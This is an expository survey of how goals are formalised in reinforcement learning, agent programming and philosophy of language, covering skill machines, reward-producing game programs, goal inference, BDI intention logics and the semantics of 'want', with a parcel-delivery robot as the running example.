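The red lift is best for the goal "hall" and the green lift is best for "lab", but the blue lift always succeeds for "hall or lab". A robot that combines separate values for the hall and the lab will never choose the blue lift, because it is worse for each room taken alone. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this can happen on a large scale, since for n end states there are environments in which each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of accepted end states requires a different action. In their tests on a grid with 16 goals, combined policies were close to the best possible when moves rarely slipped and fell further behind as slipping increased.

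### Whether "not lab" keeps the robot out

In the grid with four rooms, an agent reaches a goal only if it chooses the action "stay" there, so it can pass through one goal on the way to another. Under this rule, "not lab" rules out only stopping in the lab. "Office and not lab" is therefore the same task as "office", since both accept only the office as an end state. The robot goes through the lab because that route is worth 1.8 and the hall route 1.7.

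The formal definition of the algebra also allows end states that finish the trip as soon as the robot enters them. If the lab and the office are both of this type, a robot that enters the lab can go no further, and the only way to the office is through the hall. All tasks share the same end states, so this is already true of the task "office", and adding "and not lab" makes no difference under either rule.

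As in classical planning, the designer has to add the fact been-in-lab to the state so that "not" can exclude the end state in which the robot is in the office but has been in the lab.

### Order and prohibition in skill machines

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) adds this kind of memory to the algebra and uses it to achieve goals written in temporal logic. The designer lists basic statements, such as "in the office", and chooses some of them as constraints. During a trip, the state records every constraint whose truth has changed since the start. The agent learns an extended value function, called a skill primitive, for each statement and each constraint, and can combine these primitives with "and", "or" and "not" as before.

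The agent handles a new formula in four steps:

1. A program translates the formula into a reward machine. For the parcel robot, the machine can be the one with the states "under way", "delivered" and "failed".
2. The agent works out the value of each transition in the machine. From "under way", entering the office leads to a reward, and entering the lab leads to a state from which no reward is possible.
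3. For each machine state, it combines skill primitives into one skill that achieves the best transition while avoiding the worthless ones. Here the skill is to reach the office without having entered the lab.
4. It follows that skill until the machine changes state, then switches to the skill for the new state.

This time the robot takes the hall route. A goal with ordered steps, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to the office, has a machine with more states and a separate skill for each state.

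Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting policy always satisfies the formula if actions have deterministic effects and the agent can achieve every condition on the machine's transitions from every state of the environment. Blocking the stairs in the parcel building breaks the second assumption, because the robot can no longer reach the office without entering the lab.

The policy may also take a longer route than necessary, because each skill is the best only for its own step, like the separate policies that an agent can learn for a reward machine's transitions. Step 2 uses the reward machine but not the map, so if a formula allows the robot to collect coffee and mail in either order, the two orders look equally good however far apart the places are.

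In a simulated office, the agent trained 11 skill primitives for 100,000 steps and reused them for four tasks, all of which forbade breaking decorations. In the hardest task, it had to deliver all the mail, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol four rooms. Without further training, the skill machines performed almost optimally. Ordinary Q-learning failed completely on the hardest task in 400,000 steps. Agents that started from the skill machines and continued to learn did best overall, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues recommend this approach whenever the shortest route matters.

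The guarantee covers exact skill primitives, which a neural network only approximates. In a video game with camera images, average results were close to optimal, but agents sometimes failed on the tasks with the most difficult constraints, such as to keep collecting objects that were blue or square, but never blue squares. If the robot learned its skills with a neural network, the theorem alone does not guarantee that it will always stay out of the lab.

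The designer also has to choose the constraints before training. With ten basic statements, each also used as a constraint, there are 2²⁰ possible end states, or about a million, although many may never occur. The office agent had only one constraint, concerning the decorations. A parcel robot that has learned to keep track of the lab can combine "never in the lab" with any new delivery, but it would need more training to follow an instruction to stay out of the hall.

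## Games people invent, written as programs

A skill machine can enforce only the constraints its designer chose before training. People add new ones freely, as when they invent a game and decide that a throw counts only if the player is standing on the rug. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected such games and wrote each as a short program that takes a record of someone's behaviour and returns a score.

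Their participants explored a simulated child's bedroom online, with balls, blocks, a bin and ordinary furniture. Each had to invent a single-player game with a scoring system, using the objects in the room. They described the game in three text boxes, for preparation (optional), play and scoring, and could then try it and revise it. This produced 98 usable games and 382 recordings of people moving around the room. Participants drew on everyday knowledge of objects. Several games involved stacking blocks and a few involved throwing them, but nobody proposed stacking balls. One participant who chose a large beach ball said it should land on the bin, because it would not fit inside.

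### The four parts of a game program

Davidson and colleagues first tried to translate the games into PDDL, the planning format, and added new elements where PDDL had no counterpart. Every program in the resulting language has *preferences*, which describe events to look for, and *scoring* rules, which convert counts of those events into points. A program may also have a *setup*, which specifies how to arrange the room, and *terminal conditions*, which end the game.

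The game below uses two preferences from their paper. One covers throwing a ball into a bin from the rug, and the other, slightly generalised here, covers any throw of a ball. The setup, ending and points are additions for illustration, and the notation is simplified.

| Line | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setup | conserved: on(bin, bed) |
| 2 | Preference "attempt", for some ball | once: holds(player, ball) |
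| 3 | | hold: moving(ball) ∧ ¬holds(player, ball) |
| 4 | | once: ¬moving(ball) |
| 5 | Preference "basket", for some ball | once: holds(player, ball) ∧ on(player, rug) |
| 6 | | hold: moving(ball) ∧ ¬holds(player, ball) |
| 7 | | once: ¬moving(ball) ∧ in(ball, bin) |
| 8 | Terminal condition | count(attempt) ≥ 3 |
| 9 | Scoring | 5 × count(basket) |

Line 1 requires the bin to be on the bed and, because the condition is "conserved", to stay there during play. A condition that put the balls on the desk would have to be marked as optional, since the player needs to pick them up.

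Lines 2 to 4 describe a throw, in which the player has the ball, then the ball moves without the player holding it, then it stops. "Once" means a condition is true in a single state, and "hold" means it is true in every state between the conditions before and after it. Lines 5 to 7 describe a successful throw in the same way, but the player has to be on the rug and the ball has to stop in the bin. The three conditions must follow one another without a gap, so line 5 has to be true in the last state before the player lets go. A player who picks up the ball on the rug but throws it from the doorway earns no points.

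To score a recording, an interpreter converts the program into a state machine and runs it through the recorded states one by one.

| State | What the recording contains | Attempts so far | Baskets so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player on the rug, holding the first ball | 0 | 0 |
| 2–3 | First ball in the air | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | First ball at rest in the bin | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Player on the rug, holding the second ball | 1 | 1 |
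| 6 | Second ball in the air | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Second ball at rest on the floor | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | Player beside the desk, holding the third ball | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | Third ball in the air | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | Third ball at rest in the bin | 3 | 1 |

The third throw lands in the bin but does not count as a basket, because the player was off the rug. It still counts as the third attempt, so the game ends with a score of 5.

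Other counting rules would give the same events a different score. With "count once", a second basket would add nothing. With "count once per objects", each ball could score only once, so the player would need a new ball to score again. In PDDL3, a trajectory either satisfies a preference or does not, and the metric counts violated preferences. The game program instead finds every stretch of the recording that satisfies a preference, so it can reward repeated success.

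Davidson and colleagues also translate their operators into temporal logic. In the symbols used for LTL, a recording contains at least one attempt with a given ball if it satisfies

◇(holds ∧ ○((moving ∧ ¬holds) U ¬moving)).

The preferences in a program are therefore close to temporal formulas, and the scoring rules add counting and arithmetic.

The language has no basic statement for throwing, so a ball that the player drops also satisfies lines 2 to 4. Another preference in the paper, "ballDroppedInBin", uses the same condition as line 6 to describe a drop. When Davidson and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 translate that preference back into English, it wrote that the player "throws the ball". The program does not preserve the difference between dropping and throwing, which may have mattered to the person who invented the game.

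### The delivery goal as a program

The parcel robot's goal fits the same format. Suppose the designer prefers delivery by the hall to delivery through the lab, and either route to no delivery.

| Line | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setup | optional: at(robot, dock) ∧ at(parcel, dock) |
| 2 | Preference "delivery" | once: game-start |
| 3 | | hold: ¬at(parcel, office) |
| 4 | | once: at(parcel, office) |
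| 5 | Preference "clean delivery" | once: game-start |
| 6 | | hold: ¬at(robot, lab) |
| 7 | | once: at(parcel, office) |
| 8 | Terminal condition | count(delivery) ≥ 1, or total time ≥ 30 |
| 9 | Scoring | 0.5 × count-once(delivery) + 0.5 × count-once(clean delivery) |

The hall route scores 1, the lab route 0.5 and waiting 0. A single temporal formula could not rank these three trajectories. The score is undiscounted, so a ten-move detour around the lab still scores 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward machine that gave half credit for a delivery through the lab ranked the lab route above that detour.

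Small changes to the program can alter its formal meaning. If line 5 were at(robot, dock) instead of game-start, a robot could enter the lab, go back to the dock, take the hall route and still get full marks, because the interpreter would find a stretch of the trajectory that starts with the second visit to the dock and avoids the lab.

According to Abel and Ho, reward programs can express more than Markov reward because they add time and composition. Programs can also count without an upper limit, so they can compare how often the robot has visited the office and the lab by the end of the day, which a reward machine cannot do. But the language has no discount factor, so it is unclear whether it can reproduce every ordering of policies that a discounted reward produces.

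### Common and rare expressions

Davidson and colleagues counted how often the 98 programs reuse the same expressions. They treated each temporal operator and its condition as one structure and ignored which objects it mentions, so "once: the player holds a ball" and "once: the player holds a block" count as the same structure. Of the 126 structures, the five most common accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences. The most common, with 62 occurrences, was the condition in lines 3 and 6 of the throwing game, that something moves while nobody holds it. Half of the structures (63) appeared only once and together made up about 12% of occurrences.

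They interpret the common structures as evidence that people build goals from shared parts, and the rare ones as evidence of creativity. But some of this pattern must come from the translators, who revised the language as they worked through the games. Once they had settled on a way to write a throw, every throwing game would contain it. A structure that appears only once may express an unusual idea, or a common idea that is awkward to write in this language.

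### Generating new games

A grammar makes it easy to produce new goals, since any combination it allows is a valid program, but most random combinations are useless. Davidson and colleagues therefore trained a *fitness function* to score how closely a program g resembles the games people made:

f(g) = θ · φ(g).

Here φ(g) is a list of 89 features of the program, each between 0 and 1, and θ is a list of learned weights. Some features describe the program's form, such as its size or whether it defines a preference that the scoring never uses. Others measure how typical its expressions are of human games. Two features estimate what is physically possible by checking which of the program's conditions at least one participant brought about in the recordings.

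To learn the weights, they needed bad games as well as good ones. They made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by deleting a random part of the program and growing a new one from the grammar. A corrupted throwing game might require the bin to end up inside the ball. Training adjusts the weights to increase

exp f(real) / (exp f(real) + Σ exp f(corrupted)),

which approaches 1 as the real game outscores its corrupted rivals. In a check with 20 games held out of training, those games scored almost exactly as well as the 78 used for training, so the function had not merely memorised its examples.

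The search fills an archive of 2,000 cells, which differ in how many preferences a game has, what kinds they are and whether there is a setup. Searching only for the highest score would have produced many versions of the same simple throwing game. The search starts from random programs and never uses the human games directly. At each step, the program picks a game from the archive, changes it or swaps part of it with another game, and works out which cell the result belongs in. It keeps the new game if that cell is empty or holds a less fit game.

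After about six million candidates, every cell was full, and 1,889 of the 2,000 games were fitter than the least fit human game. The same number of random samples from the grammar filled only 251 cells. Fitness dropped sharply when the search didn't swap parts between games. Participants had at some point satisfied every component of 76% of the games generated with the features based on recordings, compared with 29% of those generated without them.

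### How people judged the games

High fitness shows only that the search worked, so Davidson and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate games without knowing where they came from. The set consisted of 30 games that participants had invented, 30 generated games from the same archive cells ("matched"), and 30 generated games from cells that no human game occupied ("unmatched"). The raters gave 892 evaluations, each on seven five-point scales.

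| Average rating | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

None of the differences between human and matched games was statistically significant. The matched games were not simply copies, because the same recordings satisfied parts of both games more than half the time in only 7 of the 30 pairs. Unmatched games were clearly less understandable, fun and human-like. Davidson and colleagues had excluded the ten least fit of the original 40 unmatched games. Fitness predicted all three ratings, so including those games would probably have widened the gap.

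The result for matched games is weaker than it sounds. Raters scored even the human-made games below the midpoint of 3 for human-likeness, and they agreed little with one another. They also read descriptions written by GPT-4 for all the games, which may have made the human games sound less natural. After adjustment for fitness, human games scored higher than matched ones on human-likeness, but the difference was just short of significance (P = 0.056).

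The parts of the generated games often did not fit together. One game gave points for throwing balls but took them away when a ball landed in the bin. Another combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks for no apparent reason, and a third multiplied its score by 0.4. Each of these is a well-formed goal with a definite meaning, but it is hard to see why anyone would adopt it. The highest fitness scores went mostly to simple throwing games, and raters found fitter games less creative.

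### What hand translation may lose

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their translations probably lose some of what participants meant. They left out six games as unclear or underspecified and two more as too complex, so the remaining 98 are the ones that best suited the method.

As a check, they ran the recordings through the programs. Of the 249 preferences and setups in the 98 games, 226 had been satisfied by at least one participant. Eighty-six participants had satisfied some part of their own game, and 56 had satisfied all of it. This is useful evidence that the programs describe things people can do, but weaker evidence that each program captures what the game's inventor intended, because anyone who throws a ball into the bin satisfies part of many throwing games, even games whose rules they never thought of. A participant's failure to satisfy their own game is also ambiguous,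 because they may have missed every throw or not bothered to play.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, made it easier to check whether a program matches the goal a person invented. Participants launched a ball at a chosen power and angle in a two-dimensional game with bins, conveyor belts and portals. They invented 394 goals, assigned points to each outcome and scored at least six of their own shots per goal. A language model translated the goals into programs, and the researchers corrected them. If a program gives a shot 10 points and the participant gave it 5, either the translation is wrong or the participant made an arithmetic mistake.

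The same experiment suggests that people can set a goal without knowing what it requires. After playing, participants tended to rate a goal as harder if a slight error in power or angle would lose many points (a correlation of 0.22). Their predictions of difficulty before playing showed no such relationship.

### Inferring combined goals from behaviour

People also work out each other's goals, and here too it matters which goals they can represent. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, modelled an observer who considers desires built from simple ones with "and", "or" and "then". Someone might want coffee and milk, or else just tea, and then a scone. There are three ways to satisfy this desire: tea then scone, coffee then milk then scone, or milk then coffee then scone. The model calls each of these an intention, and assumes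 that people usually choose one with a high utility U, meaning its reward minus the cost of getting there:

P(intention) ∝ exp(U / τ).

The smaller τ is, the more reliably they choose the best one. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, adding up the probability of the observed actions A under every intention I that would satisfy a desire D:

P(D | A) ∝ P(D) × Σ P(A | I) P(I | D).

The prior P(D) favours desires with shorter expressions.

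Suppose that places A and C are equally near and someone walks to A and then to C. Only that order satisfies the desire "A then C", while either order satisfies "A and C". Both orders require the same amount of walking, so a person who wanted "A and C" would have chosen the observed order only half the time. The two expressions are equally long, so "A then C" is twice as likely as "A and C". If the person does the same thing the next day, it becomes four times as likely.

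In the experiment, 33 people looked at 19 drawings, each showing someone's route to one or more of three places on one or two days. For each drawing, they rated how likely three desires were. They favoured "A then C" in this case, and more strongly after a second identical day. Across all trials, the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.92. A rival model, which gave probability 1 to any behaviour that satisfied a desire and 0 to the rest, had a correlation of 0.80. It could not explain the preference for "A then C", because the route satisfies both desires equally well.

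The gap between the models was statistically reliable but may be small, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.18. Both models used the same grammar and the same preference for short expressions. The comparison therefore shows that observers consider how likely a desire is to produce a particular route, but it does not test whether they build desires from "and", "or" and "then". People also rated only the model's top three desires, so they could not propose a reading outside its grammar.

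The 2025 launching study extends this approach to goals with points. Given several candidate goals and six or more shots, its method calculates the score of all 36,000 possible shots under each goal. It blurs these scores slightly across neighbouring powers and angles, so that a near miss still counts as evidence that the player was aiming for the bin. It then assigns higher probability to shots that score well, and picks the goal under which the observed shots are most likely. Choosing from a short list is much easier than working out a goal from scratch, and Davidson and colleagues present the method only as a proof of concept.

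### Whether people represent goals as programs

A program that returns the right score for every recording captures the meaning of a game, but the player may represent the game in some other form. A set of reward machines could often give the same scores. The experiment also encouraged program-like answers, since it required a scoring system and had separate boxes for setup, play and scoring. Davidson and colleagues doubt that every goal could be written this way. They suggest that a probability distribution over programs might represent a goal such as doing well in school better than any single program.

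To find out which form people use, researchers would need to look at what people find easy or hard. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) criticise turning every goal directly into a reward function, whether people specify the goals or agents set their own. Abel and Ho summarise the argument as saying that representations of the same goal can differ in how well they combine, how well they generalise and how quickly an agent learns from them. In slides for a talk, Davidson and Gureckis note that programs combine by default because a grammar defines them, whereas one learned approach from 2019 generalised to new objects but not to negation. For example, a designer who wants to keep the parcel robot out of the hall as well as the lab only has to add a condition to line 6 of the delivery program, though the new program would not tell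 the robot how to find another route.

Some evidence from neuroscience suggests that composition matters to behaviour. Abel and Ho cite a 2025 paper by Bakermans and colleagues on how the hippocampal formation, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, constructs future behaviour through composition and replay.

People may also change the form of a goal as they use it. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that people learn efficiently when they can compress complex information about a goal into a stable reward function. People who processed rewards faster also learned better, consistent with the idea that judging success becomes automatic and leaves more attention for learning. If so, someone who invents a throwing game might start with something like a program and, after enough throws, simply see a ball in the bin as good.

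## Intention logics and the consequences of a goal

Someone who throws a ball into a bin expects to hear it land, but the noise is not normally part of their goal. Several logics of goals make this distinction hard to draw because they treat whatever follows from a goal as another goal. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver a parcel to an office, and it believes that a motion sensor will switch on the light when it enters. In these logics, switching on the light would also be its goal.

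### Goals as sets of possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could go. Logicians represent an agent's beliefs by the set of worlds it considers possible, and the agent believes p if p is true in all of them. They can represent its goals in the same way, using the set of worlds it has chosen to aim for. The agent has the goal p if p is true in every chosen world.

Suppose that p entails q, so that q is true in every world where p is true. If the agent has the goal p, then p is true in every chosen world, so q is too, and the agent also has the goal q. Goals are therefore closed under logical consequence. A robot with the goal "the parcel is in the office" also has the goal "the parcel is in the office or the lab". It also has every logical truth as a goal, such as "the parcel is in the office or it is not".

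A parcel could be in a dark office without contradiction, so logic alone does not make the light a goal. The light is a goal only if it comes on in every chosen world, and whether it does depends on how those worlds relate to the robot's beliefs. The side-effect problem is to explain how an agent can expect a result from achieving its goal without having that result as a goal.

### Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention

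Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics formalise the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. According to *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), Bratman thinks an intention involves a commitment that an ordinary desire lacks. People who intend to do something tend not to reconsider it, plan further steps and rule out some options. For example, someone who has decided to drive to Amsterdam no longer has a reason to look up trains. By this standard, a robot that intended to switch on the light would have a reason to replace a dead bulb, but one that only expected the light to come on would deliver the parcel in the dark.

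*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in three steps. The table uses Meyer and colleagues' slightly simplified version, with the temporal operators ◇ ("eventually"), □ ("always") and U ("until").

| Attitude towards φ | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement goal | Pref ◇φ ∧ Bel ¬φ | φ eventually becomes true in every chosen world, and the agent believes φ is false now |
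| Persistent goal | AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel □¬φ)) | The agent has φ as an achievement goal and will keep it until it believes that φ is true or that φ never will be |
| Intention | PGoal φ ∧ Bel ◇∃α Happ<sub>α</sub> φ | The agent has φ as a persistent goal and believes that some action of its own will bring φ about |

Cohen and Levesque require the chosen worlds to be among those the agent considers possible. This condition, called realism, stops the robot from aiming for something it believes will not happen. It also makes everything the robot believes a goal in the basic sense of Pref, including that the earth is round.

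In Cohen and Levesque's best-known example, a patient intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt, but does not intend to be in pain. They claim that their definitions allow for this. To test the claim, suppose the robot is at the dock and believes that the office light is off. In every chosen world the robot eventually enters the office, and by realism the light then comes on. Because the robot believes the light is off now, having the light on is an achievement goal.

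Whether this goal is persistent depends on what happens next. Suppose the robot learns on the way that somebody has unplugged the sensor. The chosen worlds can now include some where the office stays dark, so having the light on is no longer an achievement goal. Yet the robot does not believe that the light is on or that it will never come on. The goal was therefore not persistent, and the robot never intended to switch on the light.

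If nobody unplugs the sensor, the robot expects the light to come on until it arrives and sees the light on. The light then meets the definition of a persistent goal, and also that of an intention, because the robot believes that its own entry will switch the light on. Rao and Georgeff (1991) make this objection in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. Under Cohen and Levesque's definitions, a patient who never stops believing that fillings hurt does intend the pain. The definitions also make present intentions depend on later events. Two robots could be in the same state at the dock, but only one would intend to switch on the light, because somebody will unplug the other's sensor an hour later.

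Meyer and colleagues cite in the definitions' favour that the following principle is invalid under them: if an agent intends φ and believes "if φ then ψ", it intends ψ. But this test is too easy, since a logic can pass it and still get the light example wrong. The principle implies far too much because, in classical logic, "if φ then ψ" is true whenever φ is false. An agent that intends φ believes that φ is false now, so it believes "if φ then ψ" for every ψ. Under the principle, a robot that intended to deliver a parcel would also intend to flood the building.

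### Rao and Georgeff's branching worlds

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude, on a par with belief and goal. Their worlds are trees in which branches represent the agent's options. For every world the agent considers possible, there must be a goal world formed by cutting away some of its branches. This ensures that the agent believes it could achieve its goals. Intention worlds relate to goal worlds in the same way.

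The agent may also have goal worlds that do not match any world it considers possible. The robot could deliver the parcel in two goal worlds, with the light coming on in one and staying off in the other. The light is then not a goal, because it is not on in every goal world, even if the robot firmly and permanently believes that the sensor will turn it on. The robot can still use this belief in its planning, for example to warn somebody who is asleep in the office. Similarly, Rao and Georgeff's patient takes a painkiller to the dentist because they expect pain, although pain is not their goal.

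This means that one of the worlds the robot aims for is one it believes cannot happen. Rao and Georgeff prove that the light does not have to be a goal, but a designer could just as well leave out the dark goal world, which would make the light a goal. The logic allows the right answer but does not explain why the light is a side effect and the delivery is not.

The extra world also doesn't stop the logical consequences of goals from being goals. If the robot has the goals p and "if p then q", it still has the goal q, and every logical truth is still a goal. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this and mention a weaker semantics that would reduce the problem, but they keep the standard one.

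Bratman also held that it is irrational to intend something you believe you will not do, but that it is not irrational to intend something without believing you will do it. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, a companion paper, concludes that the branching logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of this asymmetry. Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the asymmetry faithfully but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved.

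### When to give up

Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention includes the conditions under which an agent drops a goal. Rao and Georgeff state these conditions as separate axioms, so a designer can choose among them.

| Commitment | When the agent may drop an intention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | The robot keeps its intention even when it knows that every route is blocked |
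| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | The robot gives up if every route is blocked, but not if the recipient cancels the order |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer one of its goals | The robot can also give up if the recipient cancels |

Another of their axioms is that no intention lasts forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so the axioms imply that it will eventually believe this. This holds even for a robot locked in the dock. If the robot's beliefs are also always true, it must eventually deliver the parcel, so the axioms cannot all be true of a robot that stays locked in. Rao and Georgeff concede that such theorems are less useful than one would like, because they hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

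### Which consequences count in GOAL

An agent programming language needs a rule that a computer can apply to determine what counts as a goal. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduces the language GOAL, in which an agent stores one set of sentences as beliefs and another as goals. Every goal must be logically consistent, and the agent must not already believe it. Any sentence that a goal logically entails is also a goal if it meets both conditions.

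Here is how the accounts treat three consequences of the robot's delivery goal while the parcel is still at the dock and the light is off.

| Consequence | Achievement goal in Cohen and Levesque | Goal in Rao and Georgeff | Goal in GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is in the office or the lab | Yes | Yes, as something that eventually becomes true | Yes |
| The parcel is in the office or at the dock | No, already true | Yes, as something that eventually becomes true | No, already believed |
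| The office light is on | Yes | Not necessarily | No |

The light is not a goal in GOAL because the rule uses only logical entailment, and the robot's belief about the sensor is not a law of logic. "The parcel is in the office or the lab" is still a goal, though, and it can affect behaviour because GOAL programs choose actions by checking the agent's beliefs and goals. An action rule that applies whenever the robot has this goal could make it leave the parcel in whichever room is nearer.

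GOAL also never joins separate goals. In an example from de Boer and colleagues, an agent has the goals of being at home and being at the movies, but not the goal of being in both places at once. Joining two goals or splitting one can change the task, although replacing a goal with a logically equivalent one makes no difference. Suppose the parcel robot is in the hall with the parcel and has two goals, "the parcel is in the office" and "the robot is at the dock". It can visit the dock first, which achieves one goal, then deliver the parcel and stay in the office. If the designer instead writes a single goal, with "and" between the two conditions, the robot has to return to the dock after delivering the parcel.

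### A condition and a set of plans

Many agent languages represent a goal only as a plan to carry out. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002), in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, argue that an agent with only a plan cannot check whether it has already achieved its goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether two goals conflict. On the other hand, an agent with only a description of the desired outcome may spend too long working out what to do. They therefore write a goal as

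Goal(s, P, f),

where s is the condition to achieve, P is a set of plans for achieving it, and f is a condition under which the agent gives up. The agent stops as soon as s or f is true, even in the middle of a plan. If a plan finishes and neither is true, the agent tries again.

They illustrate this with a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. A person moves the chair, so the cat changes its plan and goes by way of a shelf. It finds food on the shelf, eats it and abandons the rest of the plan. If the person had moved the food instead, the cat would have reached the table and completed its plan without achieving its goal.

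A delivery goal might have "the parcel is in the office" as its success condition s, a hall plan and a lab plan as P, and "the office is locked" as its failure condition f. The light is not part of either condition, so the robot does not try again if the bulb is dead. This matches Bratman's distinction between intended and expected results.

The ban on the lab is harder to express. The designer can leave the lab plan out of P, but then the robot has no record of the ban and cannot take it into account when it looks for new plans. She can instead add "the robot is in the lab" to f, but then the robot gives up only after it has entered the lab and broken the ban.

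Winikoff and colleagues also require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another, whereas GOAL allows conflicting goals because the agent may achieve them at different times.

### Other types of goal

Reaching the office and staying out of the lab are different types of goal. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, cover both by defining a goal as a mental attitude that represents the courses of events an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. These courses of events can often be written as a temporal formula.

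| Type | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | ◇φ | Get the parcel to the office |
| Maintenance | □φ | Stay out of the lab |
| Maintenance for a time | φ U ψ | Stay out of the lab until the parcel is in the office |
| Perform | ◇done(a) | Ring the office bell |
| Query | ◇(Bel φ ∨ Bel ¬φ) | Find out whether the stairs are open |

The reference to effort explains why the light is not a goal more directly than the set of preferred courses of events does. The light may occur in every course of events that the robot considers possible and prefers, but the robot does nothing for the sake of the light. The drawback is that we can no longer tell from a formula alone whether something is a goal, because we also have to know what the agent is trying to do.

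A formula can also leave out part of what a type of goal involves. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe an agent that waits for something to go wrong and then fixes it, and write its goal as □(¬φ → ◇φ). Because "eventually" includes the present, this is equivalent to □◇φ, which is true if φ keeps becoming true. The formula sets no limit on how long the agent takes to fix the problem. If φ is "the office door is shut", a robot can satisfy it by leaving the door open except for one minute every December.

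### Goals in order of priority

An agent may be unable to pursue all its goals at once. In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance (2010) rank an agent's goals and compute which ones it should pursue. The agent starts with every future it considers possible, then goes through its goals from highest to lowest priority. If some remaining futures satisfy a goal, it keeps only those. If none do, it makes the goal inactive and moves on to the next.

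In their example, an agent has three goals, in order of priority: to be always rich, to get a PhD and to be always happy. It knows that a PhD is incompatible with each of the others, so it chooses to be rich and happy. If it goes bankrupt, being rich becomes impossible, so the PhD becomes active and happiness becomes inactive. In the parcel building, if staying out of the lab outranks delivery and somebody blocks the stairs, delivery becomes inactive until somebody clears them. If delivery ranks higher, the robot goes through the lab instead.

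In this example, the agent abandons the goal of being happy although it has not decided to drop that goal and happiness has not become impossible. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that such goals are less persistent than Bratman's intentions. Their agent recomputes its choices at every step, whereas Bratman thought that people form intentions partly to avoid doing this.

One way to handle side effects is to distinguish primary goals from chosen goals in general. Chosen goals include everything the agent knows is inevitable, as well as the consequences of several goals together. A primary goal comes from a single level of the ranking, without drawing on what the agent knows. Getting a tooth filled can therefore be a primary goal without pain being one. However, anything that logically follows from a single primary goal is also primary, so the robot still has the primary goal that the parcel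 is eventually in the office or the lab.

When the agent drops a goal φ, it also drops every goal in the ranking that entails φ. For example, if the robot drops the goal that the parcel is eventually in the office or the lab, it also drops the goal of getting the parcel to the office.

### What it means to "want" something

Linguists and philosophers face a similar problem with the verb "want". In Nicholas Asher's 1987 example, Nicholas wants a free trip on the Concorde. A free trip is a trip, so if wanting were closed under logical consequence, he would also want a trip on the Concorde. But he doesn't, because he would expect to have to pay for it and is not willing to.

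Irene Heim (1992), in *Presupposition Projection and the Semantics of Attitude Verbs*, starts from the worlds that a person considers possible. For each of these, she compares the most similar worlds where p is true with the most similar worlds where p is false. The person wants p if the worlds where p is true are better in every case. Suppose Nicholas likes a free flight best, then staying at home, then a flight he has to pay for, and thinks a free flight is possible but unlikely. If he stays at home in the starting world, he pays in the most similar worlds where he flies. He likes those less, so he does not want a flight. But for every starting world, the most similar worlds with a free flight are better than the most similar worlds without one, so he does want a free flight.

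Heim's account gives up closure under logical consequence but does not solve the side-effect problem. In its final version, the most similar worlds must be ones the person considers possible. Suppose a patient is undecided about having a tooth filled and is sure that she will be in pain if and only if she has it filled. The most similar worlds without pain are then ones where the tooth stays unfilled. If she prefers a painful filling to no filling, the account implies that she wants to be in pain.

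Kai von Fintel (1999) defends closure in *NPI Licensing, Strawson Entailment, and Context Dependency*. On his account, a person wants p if p is true in all the best worlds under consideration. If free flights are under consideration, Nicholas flies in all the best worlds, so he does want a trip. When we deny that he wants one, we are considering only flights he would have to pay for. This would explain why "he wants a free trip but he doesn't want a trip" can sound contradictory. However, the account has to allow the worlds under consideration to change between sentences.

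Insurance is a problem for both accounts, as Dmitry Levinson showed in 2003. A homeowner may want insurance even though the best worlds are those with no fire and no premium. Heim's comparison fails too, because starting from a world without a fire, the most similar insured world is slightly worse. Levinson adds probabilities. If there is a 1% chance of a fire that would cost $300,000, going without insurance costs $3,000 on average, so a $1,000 premium is worth paying. Wanting then resembles a preference between lotteries. Closure fails again, because a free flight can be better than the average of the alternatives while a flight of unknown price is worse.

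Milo Phillips-Brown's *Some-Things-Considered Desire* treats wanting as relative to what a person takes into account. Nicholas may want a trip considering how much he would enjoy it, but not want it considering what it would cost. This allows for mixed feelings, but it also means that whether he wants the trip has no single answer until we specify the considerations.

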